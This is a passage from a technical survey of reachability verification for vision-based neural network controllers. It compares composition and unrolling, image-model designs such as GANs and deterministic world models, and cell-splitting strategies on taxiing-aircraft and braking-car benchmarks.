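To find every safe starting cell, Cai and colleagues run the calculation backward. They first mark the unsafe cells and all cells from which the vehicle might reach an unsafe state in fewer than $m$ steps. They then mark any cell that might reach a marked cell in exactly $m$ steps, and repeat this until there are no new cells to mark, which must happen because the grid is finite. This misses no failure. With $m = 3$, for example, a failure at step 11 comes two steps after step 9, so the first stage marks the cell the vehicle occupies at step 9. Three rounds of the second stage then mark its cells at steps 6, 3 and 0.

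For the braking car, the team also avoids computing precise ranges that rounding would discard. They simulate some runs from a cell and find the smallest block of cells containing the results. They then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the car always lands inside that block. If the proof fails, they enlarge the block and try again. Each query is a yes-or-no question, which suits branch and bound.

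Unrolling more steps usually gives tighter sets but makes each problem harder, because every added step deepens the network and brings its own latent variables. With linear relaxation, approximation errors also build up over the steps, so one more step is not guaranteed to tighten the sets. Cai and colleagues stopped at two steps for the aircraft and three for the car.

### Results for the taxiing aircraft

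From a single starting cell, the grid method of Katz and colleagues finds 18 cells that the aircraft might reach in one step. Composition reduces this to 13. After two steps, the count is 55 with the grid method, 40 with composition alone, and 25 with composition and two-step unrolling.

The improvement persists over longer runs. Starting from all positions on the runway with heading errors of up to 10°, every method's reachable set shrinks towards the centreline and eventually stops changing:

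| Method | Time until the set stops changing | Cells remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Grid method of Katz and colleagues | 22 s | 661 |
| Composition, one step | 22 s | 383 |
| Composition, two steps | 26 s | 240 |

Composition accounts for about two thirds of the total reduction in set size, and unrolling accounts for the rest. The old method's final set is 175% larger than the two-step method's, which means the two-step method reduces the set by about 64%. In their conclusion, Cai and colleagues incorrectly call this a 175% reduction.

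A smaller set near the centreline makes little practical difference here, because the old method could already show that the aircraft ends up near the centre. The extra precision matters more in a harder test, where Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, leaving a quarter as many to analyse, and started the aircraft within 9 m of the centreline. Only the two-step method could then prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. The sets computed by the old method and by one-step composition crossed the edge after 3 s.

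In another variant, they gave the controller less training, so it returned to the centre more slowly. The old method failed at 15 s, while both new ones succeeded. A controller that converges quickly shrinks the reachable set at each step, which offsets some of the overapproximation. Errors have more time to accumulate with a slower controller, even if it is safe.

### Results for the braking car

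The car was much harder to verify. The table shows how many of the 10,000 cells Cai and colleagues verified with each amount of unrolling. The last column counts the cells that the three-step method did not verify but that did not fail in simulation.

| Network and control rate | Failure found in simulation | Verified, one step | Verified, two steps | Verified, three steps | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
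| Convolutional, 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional, 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Attention, 10 Hz | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

At 20 Hz, one-step composition verified no cells, not even those in which the car is nearly stationary and 60 m from the obstacle. The method of Katz and colleagues is even looser, so it cannot verify any either. Akinwande and colleagues later used a different procedure to prove that 3,867 of the 3,868 unresolved cells are safe in the model.

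The car's published braking constants differ between papers, which matters to anyone reproducing these results. Cai and colleagues give the deceleration as 0.0042 + 0.009$u$. If this were in m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s would take about 19 minutes to stop at full braking. The constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model, 2.53 and 5.40 m/s², are 600 times larger. The two versions agree if the printed numbers give the change in speed per 0.05 s step, with speed measured in units of 30 m/s.

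### Why slower control was easier to verify

Slowing the controller from 20 Hz to 5 Hz cut the unresolved cells from 3,868 to 348, even though a slower controller responds later and should be less safe. In simulation it was only slightly less safe, with 4.4% more failing cells.

This is because the slower controller takes fewer steps to cover the same time, so the method rounds to the grid less often. It rounds every 0.05 s at 20 Hz with one-step analysis, but only every 0.6 s at 5 Hz with three-step analysis. Each rounding can make the car appear up to 0.6 m closer to the obstacle than it is, so the error can grow by as much as 12 m per second of driving in the first case and 1 m in the second.

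The results depend almost entirely on this interval between roundings, and hardly at all on whether the verifier passes through the networks once or twice within it. When the method rounds every 0.1 s, it verifies 384 cells at 20 Hz with two steps and 390 at 10 Hz with one step. When it rounds every 0.2 s, again under two different settings, it verifies 2,892 and 2,859 cells.

A short calculation suggests why the one-step method failed completely at 20 Hz. Every car that stops must pass through the slowest row of cells, from 0 to 0.3 m/s. For the computed set to leave that row, the fastest car in it must lose 0.3 m/s before the next rounding. With 0.05 s between roundings, this requires a braking command of at least 0.64. If the network brakes more gently at such low speeds, which would be reasonable, the computed car keeps creeping forward until it hits the obstacle. With 0.1 s between roundings,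 a command of 0.09 is enough. With 0.15 s, the car leaves the row even without braking. The numbers of verified cells at these three intervals are 0, about 390 and 2,669.

However, slowing the controller changes the system. A proof for a car that updates its braking command at 5 Hz does not apply to the same car at 20 Hz. Faster control usually performs better, so it would be a mistake to choose a control rate mainly to make verification easier. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* describes this as a direct conflict between control and verification, and considers the extreme case in which the aircraft's steering responds continuously, where a step-by-step method would need infinitely many steps.

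The method fits a linear formula to the steering angle for each cell and adds an interval that covers the largest difference between the formula and the network. A standard tool for differential equations can then compute how the aircraft's position, heading and steering change together. Like composition, this keeps the link between state and command. However, the formula must hold everywhere the aircraft goes during the time step, and that region is unknown until the reachable set has been computed. The method therefore guesses a region from simulations, enlarges it, computes the set, and starts again with a larger region if the set extends beyond it. Existing verifiers also had difficulty checking the formula against the network.

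Unrolling may be less useful for methods that do not round to a grid. Akinwande and colleagues carry a box forward from each starting cell, without rounding it to whole cells, and use unrolling only where this and further splitting fail. On the same 20 Hz system, unrolling settled only three cells. They have not determined why. A plausible reason is that unrolling mostly removed grid error for Cai and colleagues, and Akinwande and colleagues' method does not have that error.

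### What the extra precision costs

Cai and colleagues ran their experiments on several machines with different processors and converted the times to their equivalents on a single machine, so the following figures are rough.

| System | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, exact star sets | 51 h | 3,955 h | not run |
| Braking, convolutional network | 125 h | 169 h | 374 h |
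| Braking, attention network | 2,631 h | 3,113 h | 3,609 h |

For the aircraft, the second step increased the average analysis time per cell by a factor of 77, from 11 seconds to over 14 minutes. Exact analysis passes every star from the first copy of the network through the second, where it can split again. If each copy splits a set into $S$ stars, two copies can produce $S^2$ stars. The whole computation, for images of 128 pixels, took the equivalent of 165 days on one machine and reduced the final set from 383 cells to 240. One-step composition achieved the larger reduction in a small fraction of that time.

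With linear relaxation, verification time grows much more slowly because the verifier does not have to track every combination of active and inactive neurons. For the convolutional braking network, verifying three steps took only three times as long as verifying one. This makes the layer form the more promising of the two for systems with large images, even though its sets are looser.

The attention network is the largest system in the study. It takes the colour images as input, which have 24 times as many values as the taxiing images and three times as many as the grey braking images. Verifying it took 21 times as long as verifying the convolutional network at one step, and about ten times as long at three steps. This comparison cannot separate the effect of image size from that of architecture, because the attention system also has 22 convolutional layers instead of eight, plus two attention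 layers. Its generator alone has about nine times as many parameters, according to Akinwande and colleagues' counts.

More surprisingly, the attention and convolutional systems have almost the same number of verified cells at 10 Hz, with 390 each for one step and 5,707 and 5,739 respectively for three. Tripling the number of pixel values and changing the architecture made the proof far slower but hardly any weaker. This fits the evidence that rounding to the grid was the main source of error. It doesn't show that larger images never weaken the proof, because each latent variable is restricted to ±0.01, so the images at a given distance barely vary. With a wider range, the bounds on the image layer might well become the limiting factor.

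It is also unclear how easily others could repeat the result for the attention generator. Akinwande and colleagues could not fit its verification problem in memory, and they point out that Cai and colleagues report no result for it at 20 Hz. Both groups build on linear relaxation, so the discrepancy probably comes from how they computed and batched the bounds, but neither paper explains it.

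## Can the image model itself be made easier to verify?

Researchers can redesign the image model to make the proof easier, because they train it themselves and the vehicle never uses it. Composition and unrolling instead leave the model unchanged and try to lose less precision in the analysis around it.

A proof covers only the images the model can produce, so it has little bearing on a real camera unless the model reproduces the variation in light, weather and surroundings that the camera records. But every layer that helps capture this variation gives the verifier more to bound, and every latent variable enlarges the set of images at each state. Katz and colleagues distilled their generator into a smaller network to make verification easier. *Deterministic World Models for Closed-loop Reachability Analysis of End-to-End Vision-based Control* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes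 a three-way tension between the diversity of the images, their accuracy and the ease of verifying the model.

Researchers address this tension mainly through their choice of inputs to the image model. An autoencoder takes only latent variables, Geng and colleagues' model takes only the state, and a third design takes the state and a few measurable physical quantities.

### Autoencoders

A variational autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an image into a few latent variables and a decoder network that approximately reconstructs the image from them. The training loss is the squared difference between the original and reconstructed images plus a penalty that keeps the latent values close to a chosen probability distribution, so that nearby values give similar images.

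Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an autoencoder on grey images of 80×64 pixels from a car driving round a track in CARLA. It compresses the 5,120 pixels into eight latent variables. To check that a controller steers right in right-hand bends, they collected the latent values of images labelled with right turns. They drew samples near the centre of this group, took the smallest convex shape containing them, and widened it slightly. They joined the decoder to the controller and used α,β-CROWN to check that the steering angle has the correct sign for every point in the shape.

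For two controllers, α,β-CROWN proved all five steering properties on clean images, each in under a second. Parameshwaran and Wang then retrained the autoencoder on images with altered brightness or motion blur and repeated the checks. Of these 50 checks, 45 succeeded. The larger controller, a ResNet18, failed only when brightness varied by up to 50% in either direction, while the smaller one already failed one property at 20%.

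They also ran four checks directly on the pixels, giving each pixel its own range, and these took about 7 to 11 times as long. The two methods cover different sets of images, so the speedup doesn't mean the autoencoder gives the same guarantee in less time.

The labels are a weaker part of the method, which assumes that every point in the convex shape stands for an image with the same correct action. A point halfway between two right-hand bends may not decode to a right-hand bend. The formal definition also selects images by the controller's output. If the labels come from that output, the check only tests whether the controller is consistent across similar images, so a controller that is consistently wrong could pass.

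The main limitation for closed-loop verification is that the decoder doesn't take the vehicle's state as input. After one step, the verifier can compute where the vehicle will be, but not which latent values correspond to the view from there. Parameshwaran and Wang leave reachability analysis to future work.

### A world model without latent variables

Geng and colleagues instead use a decoder as the world model. Its only input is the vehicle's state, so $\hat P(x)$ is a single image. The later revision of their paper, *Action-Guided Reachability*, contains the measurements on 96×96 images described earlier.

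The decoder is small, with about 31,000 parameters as calculated from its layer sizes. Most of them are in the fully connected layer just before the first grid of features. After the last convolution, the decoder clamps each pixel value to the range from 0 to 1. The clamp is piecewise linear, like a ReLU, so the whole image model is piecewise linear.

Without latent variables, all the variation in a set of images comes from the range of states, so shrinking a cell to a single state leaves only one image. With a conditional GAN, the latent variables would still produce a set of images at a single state, and splitting the cells could not remove that variation.

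Geng and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 state-image pairs for each system. They could use ordinary supervised training because they treated the image as a function of the state.

### Matching the controller's commands

A generated image affects the vehicle only through the command that the controller computes from it. If

$$C(\hat P(x)) = C(P(x))$$

for every state $x$, then the surrogate system and the original follow exactly the same path from every start, however little the two images resemble each other. Conversely, an image can look almost perfect and still produce the wrong command.

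The average pixel error is a poor guide. Suppose a distant obstacle covers 4×4 pixels of a 96×96 image. If the decoder leaves it out and gets each of those pixels wrong by 1, the mean squared error is 16/9,216, or about 0.0017. If the decoder draws the obstacle correctly but makes the whole image too bright by 0.05, the error is 0.0025. Training on this error alone would therefore favour the image without the obstacle.

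Geng and colleagues therefore weight each pixel by how much it matters to the controller. They cover a small square of the camera image with the same part of a reference image and record how far the command changes, then repeat this with the square in other positions. A pixel's score is the average change over all squares that covered it. They rescale the scores in each image so that they run from 0 to 1, and call the result a saliency map, $\psi$. The reconstruction loss for a camera image $o$ and a generated image $\hat o$ of $H \times W$ pixels is

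$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(\hat o_{ij} - o_{ij})^2, \qquad w_{ij} = w_l + (w_h - w_l)\,\psi_{ij},$$

where $w_l$ is a low weight for pixels the controller ignores and $w_h$ is a high weight for those it relies on. In the example, let the obstacle's pixels have weight 10 and all others weight 1. Leaving out the obstacle now costs about 0.017, while the brightness error still costs about 0.0025.

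A second loss compares the commands directly:

$$L_{\text{ctrl}} = \lVert C(\hat o) - C(o) \rVert^2, \qquad L = L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda L_{\text{ctrl}}.$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.001 so that this control-consistency loss doesn't dominate. That seems wise, because a decoder trained only on commands could learn pixel patterns that trigger the right command but look nothing like camera images.

The image model also has to reproduce the controller's mistakes. If the controller brakes too late on a real image, the loss is lower when the controller also brakes too late on the generated image. But the loss is averaged over the training images, so a failure confined to a few states has little effect on it. The image model also depends on one particular controller, so retraining that controller would probably mean retraining the image model too.

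Changing the controller is another option. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a safety loss to the controller's training. They tested the result in three simulators and on a physical miniature car.

### How much removing the latent variables helps

On all four of their test systems, Geng and colleagues found the world model both more accurate than a conditional GAN and easier to verify. Its mean squared pixel error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower, and its error in the controller's command was 1.6 to 16.9 times lower. With the same starting boxes and verifier, its intervals between the smallest and largest possible safety margins were 1.9 to 69 times narrower, and its reachable sets were 2 to 637 times smaller. The last range looks larger partly because it compares areas, and a set 25 times narrower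 in each of two directions has 625 times less area.

An earlier version of the paper isolates the effect of the control-consistency loss. The team ran each system with the simulator's camera and with the image model, from the same starting states, and measured the largest gap between the two paths. The table gives an upper bound on this gap that holds with 95% probability.

| Image model | Cart and pole | Hill climb | Pendulum | Braking |
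|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 | 0.012 |
| World model without control-consistency loss | 0.111 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| World model with control-consistency loss | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.007 |

Replacing the GAN accounts for 78% to 99% of the total improvement. The extra loss then reduces the remaining gap by 9% to 24%. The gap is the sum of differences in position, speed or angle, so its values can't be compared across columns.

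Geng and colleagues attribute the first step to removing the latent variables, but the world model is also trained differently from the GAN, by comparing its output directly with camera images instead of using a discriminator. Isolating the effect of the latent variables would require training the same decoder in the same way with and without them.

The comparison also depends on the range of the latent variables. For closed-loop verification, the team let the GAN's latent variables vary between −0.8 and 0.8, as Katz and colleagues had done for the aircraft. Cai and colleagues used ±0.01 for the braking car, a range 80 times narrower. A range that narrow would have made the GAN's sets smaller and the comparison less one-sided.

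Even with the wide range, the GAN was usable on two systems. On the cart and pole, the verifier proved success for 76% of the starting cells that succeeded in simulation, against 85% with the world model. On the pendulum, the figures were 76% and 93%. For hill climbing and braking, the paper describes reachable sets so large that the verifier labelled every cell unsafe. But its table of scores for those two systems implies that every cell counted as a success, unless "positive" changes meaning between columns, so it would be unwise to rely on those scores.

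### Latent variables with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues keep latent variables but choose what they represent. In their model of colour images for the braking car, the only latent variable is the altitude of the sun, from 0° at the horizon to 90° overhead. A verified cell means that, in the model, the car stops in time for any sun altitude in that range. A result for latent values between −0.01 and 0.01 can't be stated in physical terms like this.

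The idea has a more general form in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025), which concerns models that learn how the world changes as well as how it looks. Such a model is physically interpretable if there is a function $v$ that translates its latent variables into physical quantities, and if

$$v(\mathrm{dyn}(z)) = \mathrm{dyn}_{\text{phys}}(v(z)).$$

Here $\mathrm{dyn}$ is the model's learned rule for predicting the next moment, and $\mathrm{dyn}_{\text{phys}}$ is the true rule. Predicting and then translating must give the same answer as translating and then applying physics. The task is easier for the braking model, which needs no translation because the equations of motion are already known and the simulator supplies the sun's altitude for every training image.

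Recording the sun's altitude also reduces the blurring caused by training by pixel comparison, because the decoder receives it as an input for each image. The decoder still averages anything else that differs between images of the same state, such as the scenery further along the road.

The team collected 13,056 images from 240 simulated runs, each with a different sun altitude. They trained the decoder with a loss that combined absolute pixel difference and a measure of structural similarity. Training took about 30 seconds on an H100. Unlike Geng and colleagues, they did not tune the decoder to the controller, so they could use one image model with several perception heads.

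### Rescaling channels

The decoder's only input is the state, which a linear layer turns into a 4×4 grid of features with 32 channels. Three transposed convolutions, each followed by batch normalisation and a ReLU, each double the grid's resolution, producing a 32×32 grid with 8 channels. A final convolution combines these into the three colour channels.

The sun's altitude $z$ enters only after the last ReLU, through an operation called feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM):

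$$\mathrm{FiLM}(h; z) = (1 + \gamma(z))\,h + \beta(z),$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear functions of $z$ plus a constant, with separate weights for each channel. Every value in a channel gets multiplied by the same number and shifted by the same amount. The decoder does this once to the eight feature channels and once to the three colour channels, and a hyperbolic tangent then keeps the pixel values between −1 and 1.

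The weights of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ start at zero, so the decoder's output does not depend on the sun at first, and training adds the sun's effect gradually. This effect uses only 44 of the model's 28,591 parameters, since each of the eleven channels has a scale and a shift with two parameters each.

This design makes verification easier because the sign of each ReLU's input depends only on the state, so the range of sun altitudes makes no ReLU in the image model unstable. In a conditional GAN, the latent variables enter at the first layer, and widening their range can make neurons unstable anywhere in the generator.

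But the same restriction limits how the sun can change the image. For a given state, the features form eight fixed pictures, and the sun's altitude changes how strongly each contributes to the three colours. This can brighten a scene or turn it orange, but it is poorly suited to shadows, which grow longer as the sun sinks, because the model could only fade a few fixed shadows in and out.

### Operations that are easy to bound

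FiLM multiplies a factor that depends on the sun by a feature that depends on the state, and linear relaxation needs linear bounds on that product. Akinwande and colleagues use the McCormick relaxation. Suppose the factor $g$ lies between $g_l$ and $g_u$, and the feature $h$ lies between $h_l$ and $h_u$. Neither $g - g_l$ nor $h - h_l$ can be negative, so their product can't be either. Multiplying it out gives

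$$gh \;\ge\; g_l h + h_l g - g_l h_l.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $g$ and $h$. The inequality $(g_u - g)(h_u - h) \ge 0$ gives a second lower bound, and the two mixed products give two upper bounds.

For example, let $g$ lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and $h$ between 0 and 1. At the midpoint, where $g = 1$ and $h = 0.5$, the true product is 0.5, and the four bounds together place it between 0.45 and 0.55. The error at the midpoint is always a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, so halving both ranges divides it by four. It disappears if the sun's altitude is fixed.

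The choice of normalisation also affects how easily the model can be verified. Image networks often rescale their features between layers to make training more stable. Batch normalisation does this by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Both are fixed after training, so it becomes a linear layer, which a verifier can handle exactly.

Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation from the features of the current image, so the verifier has to bound a division by a number that changes with the input. Suppose a layer has two features, $s$ and $-s$, where $s$ lies between 0.1 and 1. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is $s$, so layer normalisation always turns the first feature into $s/s = 1$. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets a range from 0.1 to 10. For the same feature, batch normalisation with a fixed mean of 0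 and a fixed standard deviation of 0.5 gives a range from 0.2 to 2, which is exact.

Attention layers are harder still to verify. Akinwande and colleagues compared three perception heads on the same colour image model, allowing each 10 hours on a graphics processor. They verified 120 cells with a convolutional head of 98,000 parameters, 55 with an attention head of 112,000 parameters, and only 10 with the original attention head of 1.73 million parameters. But the original head estimated distance much more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 m against 0.38 m for each of the other two.

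### Do smaller models produce worse images?

Akinwande and colleagues found that a model with fewer parameters produced more accurate images, the opposite of what one would expect. They compared each model's images with simulator images held out of their own training data, using two measures. Root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical pixel difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, and equals 1 for identical images.

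| System | Image model | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | DCGAN | 2,760,000 | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model, smallest | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model, largest | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | Conditional GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
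| Braking, colour | GAN with attention | 3,860,000 | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The colour model has about 130 times fewer parameters than the GAN it replaces, and its RMSE is 38% lower. However, it received the true sun altitude for every test image, while the GAN's latent variables stayed at the centre of their range. On the grey images, where the world model lacked this advantage, its RMSE was only 10% lower.

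The measures also favour the world models, which are trained directly to minimise pixel differences and increase structural similarity. A GAN is trained to produce images that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones, so it would score badly if it drew a plausible road with the trees in different places. Cai and colleagues did not publish the training data for the braking GANs, so those networks may have learned from somewhat different scenes.

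The taxiing comparison is more convincing because even the smallest world model did better than the distilled GAN on both measures, although the GAN had been trained on the test images and the world models had not. The GANs seem to have been larger than necessary, at least for small images of simple scenes.

These scores compare one generated image with one camera image, so they don't measure coverage, which is whether the full range of latent values produces every image that the camera might record. A proof depends on that coverage. A model can score well on typical images and still leave out the unusual ones that cause failures. The recall metric of Katz and colleagues comes closer to measuring coverage.

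### Should a proof cover several images of the same state?

Geng and colleagues argue that latent variables harm verification. These variables have no physical meaning, so nobody knows what range to allow, and a cautiously wide range includes images that the camera would never produce. In the pendulum system, changing the latent variables could move the pendulum in the image while the state stayed the same. The team calls these effects structural and says more training would not remove them.

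That is too strong for the paper's test systems. The paper defines the camera as a function that produces exactly one image for each state, so the training data contain no variation for a conditional GAN's latent variables to represent. The output of a perfectly trained GAN would therefore not depend on them. If changing the latent variables moves the pendulum in the generated image, the GAN has a modelling error because it has learned the wrong distribution.

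The objection to arbitrary ranges is stronger. A range of ±0.8 may include too many images and a range of ±0.01 too few, and without a physical interpretation there is no principled way to choose between them.

Akinwande and colleagues agree about this, but they reject the conclusion that latent variables should be removed. They argue that a deterministic model is easier to verify because it leaves out the environmental variation that makes the problem hard. They seem right about any vehicle that drives outdoors. If a car's controller brakes correctly at noon and fails at dusk, a model with one image per state cannot represent both cases, and a proof based on it might cover only lighting somewhere in between. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting. Their model loses little for a pendulum in front of a blank background.

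In practice, the two models differ less than the argument suggests. At a given state, the deterministic model produces one image, and the colour braking model produces one for each altitude of the sun. Neither model represents rain, fog or the colour of the car ahead. The physical interpretation of a latent variable also depends on having recorded the quantity it represents. The simulator provides the sun's altitude, but the released taxiing images come only with the aircraft's position and heading. Akinwande and colleagues' fidelity tests include world models whose latent variables have no physical meaning.

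Some image models take more of their structure from physics. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) derives the weights of its image network from the geometry of the camera and a known flat target. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds on each pixel's colour from a 3D model of the scene.

The shadow that misled Boeing's taxiing network would be hard for either world model to reproduce, because it appeared only on clear days shortly after noon and moved with the sun. A deterministic model trained on images from the whole day would probably draw a faint, averaged shadow at all hours. The channel-wise model could make a shadow darker or lighter with the sun's altitude, but it would have difficulty moving it across the tarmac.

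## How should the proof be divided into smaller problems?

Even an image model designed for verification gives loose bounds over a large set of states, because the images in that set differ too much. Cutting the set into smaller cells tightens the bounds, but the number of cells grows quickly, especially with more than two state variables. In one experiment in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, a verifier processed about 13,700 cells in 800 seconds. At that rate, a four-dimensional set divided into 64 parts along each dimension would take 11 days.

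Most of those cells would be smaller than necessary. One large cell may be enough for slow cars far from the obstacle, but a car that only just stops in time may need very small cells. A verifier can save a lot of work by cutting only where the bounds are inconclusive and choosing the direction of each cut well. It can also divide a proof in time by carrying the reachable set forward for part of a run and working backward from the failures for the rest.

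### Mixed cells and loose cells

Suppose a verifier proves that every car starting in a cell ends up between −0.5 m and 1.5 m from the obstacle, where a negative distance means a collision. This result is inconclusive. If the true distances range from −0.2 m to 1.1 m, the cell is mixed, meaning it contains both safe and unsafe states. If they range from 0.3 m to 0.8 m, every car stops in time and the cell is loose, meaning the verifier's range is too wide to prove it safe.

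Tighter bounds cannot prove a cell safe if it contains both safe and unsafe states, so the cut has to separate the two. If the outcome depends on the speed but hardly on the distance, cutting the range of distances just makes two cells that each still contain both. Cutting the range of speeds near the critical value gives one cell that is safe and another that is almost entirely unsafe.

A loose cell has no such border, so the best cut is the one that removes the most overapproximation, which may lie in a different direction. The computed interval is the same in both cases, so the verifier needs another way to distinguish them.

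### Predicting the border from simulations

To decide how to divide the proof, Geng and colleagues simulate 1,000 runs of the surrogate system from random starting states before verification starts. They record each run's safety margin, which is negative if the run fails. They then fit a Gaussian process to these margins. This is a statistical model that estimates a function everywhere from its values at a limited number of points. For each state $x$, it gives an estimated margin $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ that measures the estimate's uncertainty.

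If $\mu$ changes sign within an unresolved cell, the method treats the cell as mixed and cuts it along the state variable in which $\mu$ varies most. It treats every other unresolved cell as loose.

The Gaussian process also determines which cells to try first. Each cell has the priority

$$p = V \cdot \min\left\{\frac{\min_x |\mu(x)|}{W},\; 1\right\},$$

where $V$ is the cell's volume and $W$ is the width of the interval of margins computed for the larger cell it came from. The fraction compares how clear-cut the outcome should be with how loose the bounds are likely to be. Take two cells cut from a parent with $W = 0.8$. If the predicted margin is at least 0.4 throughout one and at least 0.1 throughout the other, their fractions are 0.5 and 0.125. The verifier starts with the clearer cell unless the other is more than four times as large.

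When $|\mu| \le \sigma$, the sign of the margin is uncertain, so the method splits the cell without computing bounds for it. It abandons mixed cells once they reach a minimum size.

Errors in the Gaussian process don't affect soundness, because it only influences which cells the verifier cuts, skips or tries first. Every verdict still comes from a computed reachable set. A bad prediction wastes time and leaves more cells unresolved, but it can't cause the verifier to mark an unsafe cell as verified.

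### Cutting where the commands differ

For loose cells, the method uses action-guided splitting. It considers each state variable $i$ in turn, imagines cutting the cell in half along that variable, and simulates one run from the centre of each half. The action-divergence score adds up the differences between the commands in the two runs:

$$S_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big\lVert u_t^{(1)} - u_t^{(2)} \big\rVert_1.$$

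The verifier then splits along the variable with the highest score. If the two halves lead to very different commands, separating them should narrow the range of commands the verifier has to allow for each half.

The score covers whole runs because one image doesn't show every state variable. In the cart-and-pole system, the controller has to keep the pole within 12° of upright for 20 steps. The camera shows the cart's position and the pole's angle, but not how fast either is changing. The cart's speed hardly affects whether the pole stays up and doesn't affect the first image. But it determines where the cart appears in later images, so a wide range of speeds soon produces a wide range of images.

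Geng and colleagues found that a rule that always cuts where the predicted margin varies most made only 6% of its cuts along the cart's speed, compared with 34% for action-guided splitting.

### Results in four dimensions

The four state variables in this study's braking test are distance, speed, brake strength, and deceleration without braking. The last two represent brake wear and road friction and stay constant during a run. The car starts 6 to 8 m from the obstacle at 6 to 6.4 m/s and must stop within 3.5 m of the obstacle without hitting it.

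The table shows how much of the starting set each method left unresolved when given 800 seconds on an ordinary processor. The resolved part includes cells where the verifier proved that every run fails. This is a stronger result than falsification, which needs only one failing run.

| Where the verifier cuts | Cart and pole | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Every side, without the Gaussian process | 27.46% | 87.21% |
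| Every side | 21.88% | 80.55% |
| The widest side | 17.94% | 76.39% |
| Where the predicted margin varies most | 63.36% | 60.96% |
| Where the current command is most sensitive | 86.11% | 83.25% |
| Action-guided splitting | 8.18% | 55.55% |

On the cart and pole, cutting every side of a four-dimensional cell makes 16 pieces at once and leaves 21.88% unresolved. Cutting only the widest side lowers this to 17.94%, and the action-guided rule lowers it further to 8.18%, so the rule's score accounts for only part of the total improvement.

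The rule based on the current command does badly because it never cuts variables that the current image doesn't show. It made no cuts on the cart's speed or on either of the hidden braking variables, while action-guided splitting made 53% of its braking cuts on the two hidden variables.

Even so, more than half of the braking set remained unresolved. The property requires tight bounds. The margin is the smaller of the final distance and 3.5 m minus that distance, so it can never exceed 1.75 m, and bounds loose by a metre or two are useless. The time limit was also short, so the 55.55% doesn't show what the method could achieve given a day.

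The choice of split matters much less with only two state variables. On the hill-climbing system, uniform splitting left 0.94% unresolved and action-guided splitting left 1.01%, though action-guided splitting reached 90% coverage slightly sooner. On the pendulum, action-guided splitting did no better than the rule based on the predicted margin. It therefore seems most useful when some variables affect the images without much affecting the outcome.

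### Several analyses for the same cell

Akinwande and colleagues start from a fixed grid but vary how much analysis each cell receives and what type. They apply their procedure to the car that brakes 20 times a second, whose runs last up to 238 steps.

The procedure starts with falsification because it takes little computation and avoids wasting time on cells that no sound method could prove safe. It simulates 5,000 runs from each cell with random starting states and latent values, then does a more targeted search. If a run fails, the procedure repeats it in higher-precision arithmetic to check that rounding error didn't cause the failure.

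Marking a whole cell as falsified after one failing run loses some safe states, but probably not many on a grid as fine as 100×100. If the border between safe and unsafe states rises steadily from one corner to the opposite corner, it passes through at most 199 of the 10,000 cells.

The procedure runs forward analysis on the remaining cells, carrying a box of possible states from one step to the next. The analysis verifies a cell once the highest possible speed reaches zero, and fails if the lowest possible distance reaches zero first. The procedure adjusts the slopes of the linear relaxations by gradient steps to tighten the bounds.

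If that isn't enough, the procedure cuts the cell into 2×2, 4×4 or 6×6 pieces. Each piece in a 6×6 division is 10 cm by 0.05 m/s. Three cells needed a 12×12 division. In the coarser passes, the procedure analyses every piece so that it can reuse the successful proofs. In the finer passes, it stops at the first failure because one unproved piece leaves the whole cell unproved.

### Cutting in the middle of a run

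Small starting cells may still produce large boxes later in the run. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues therefore also allow cuts at intermediate steps. If a box has grown to 4 m across by step 100, the verifier can cut it in half there and continue from each half separately. It computes new bounds for each half at all later steps, because the old ones covered the whole box.

The method computes how strongly the final bound depends on each neuron and each intermediate state, then cuts where the effect is largest. In tests on two systems without cameras, with up to 96 pieces allowed in each case, intermediate cuts gave final sets with 1.4 to 1.7 times less volume than cutting only the starting set, but took 15% to 25% longer.

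Part of that gain may come from tighter bounds on nonlinear equations of motion. The braking car's equations are linear, so any gain there would have to come from tighter bounds on the image model and controller.

### Working backward from the obstacle

Forward analysis has an inherent weakness over long runs: a larger box produces a wider set of images, which produces looser commands and an even larger box. Backward analysis instead starts with the unsafe states and finds the states that might lead to them. The two can meet partway. Let $\bar R_F$ be the computed forward set after $F$ steps, and let $\bar B$ contain every state that might reach a failure in the remaining steps. If the forward sets avoid the unsafe states up to step $F$, and

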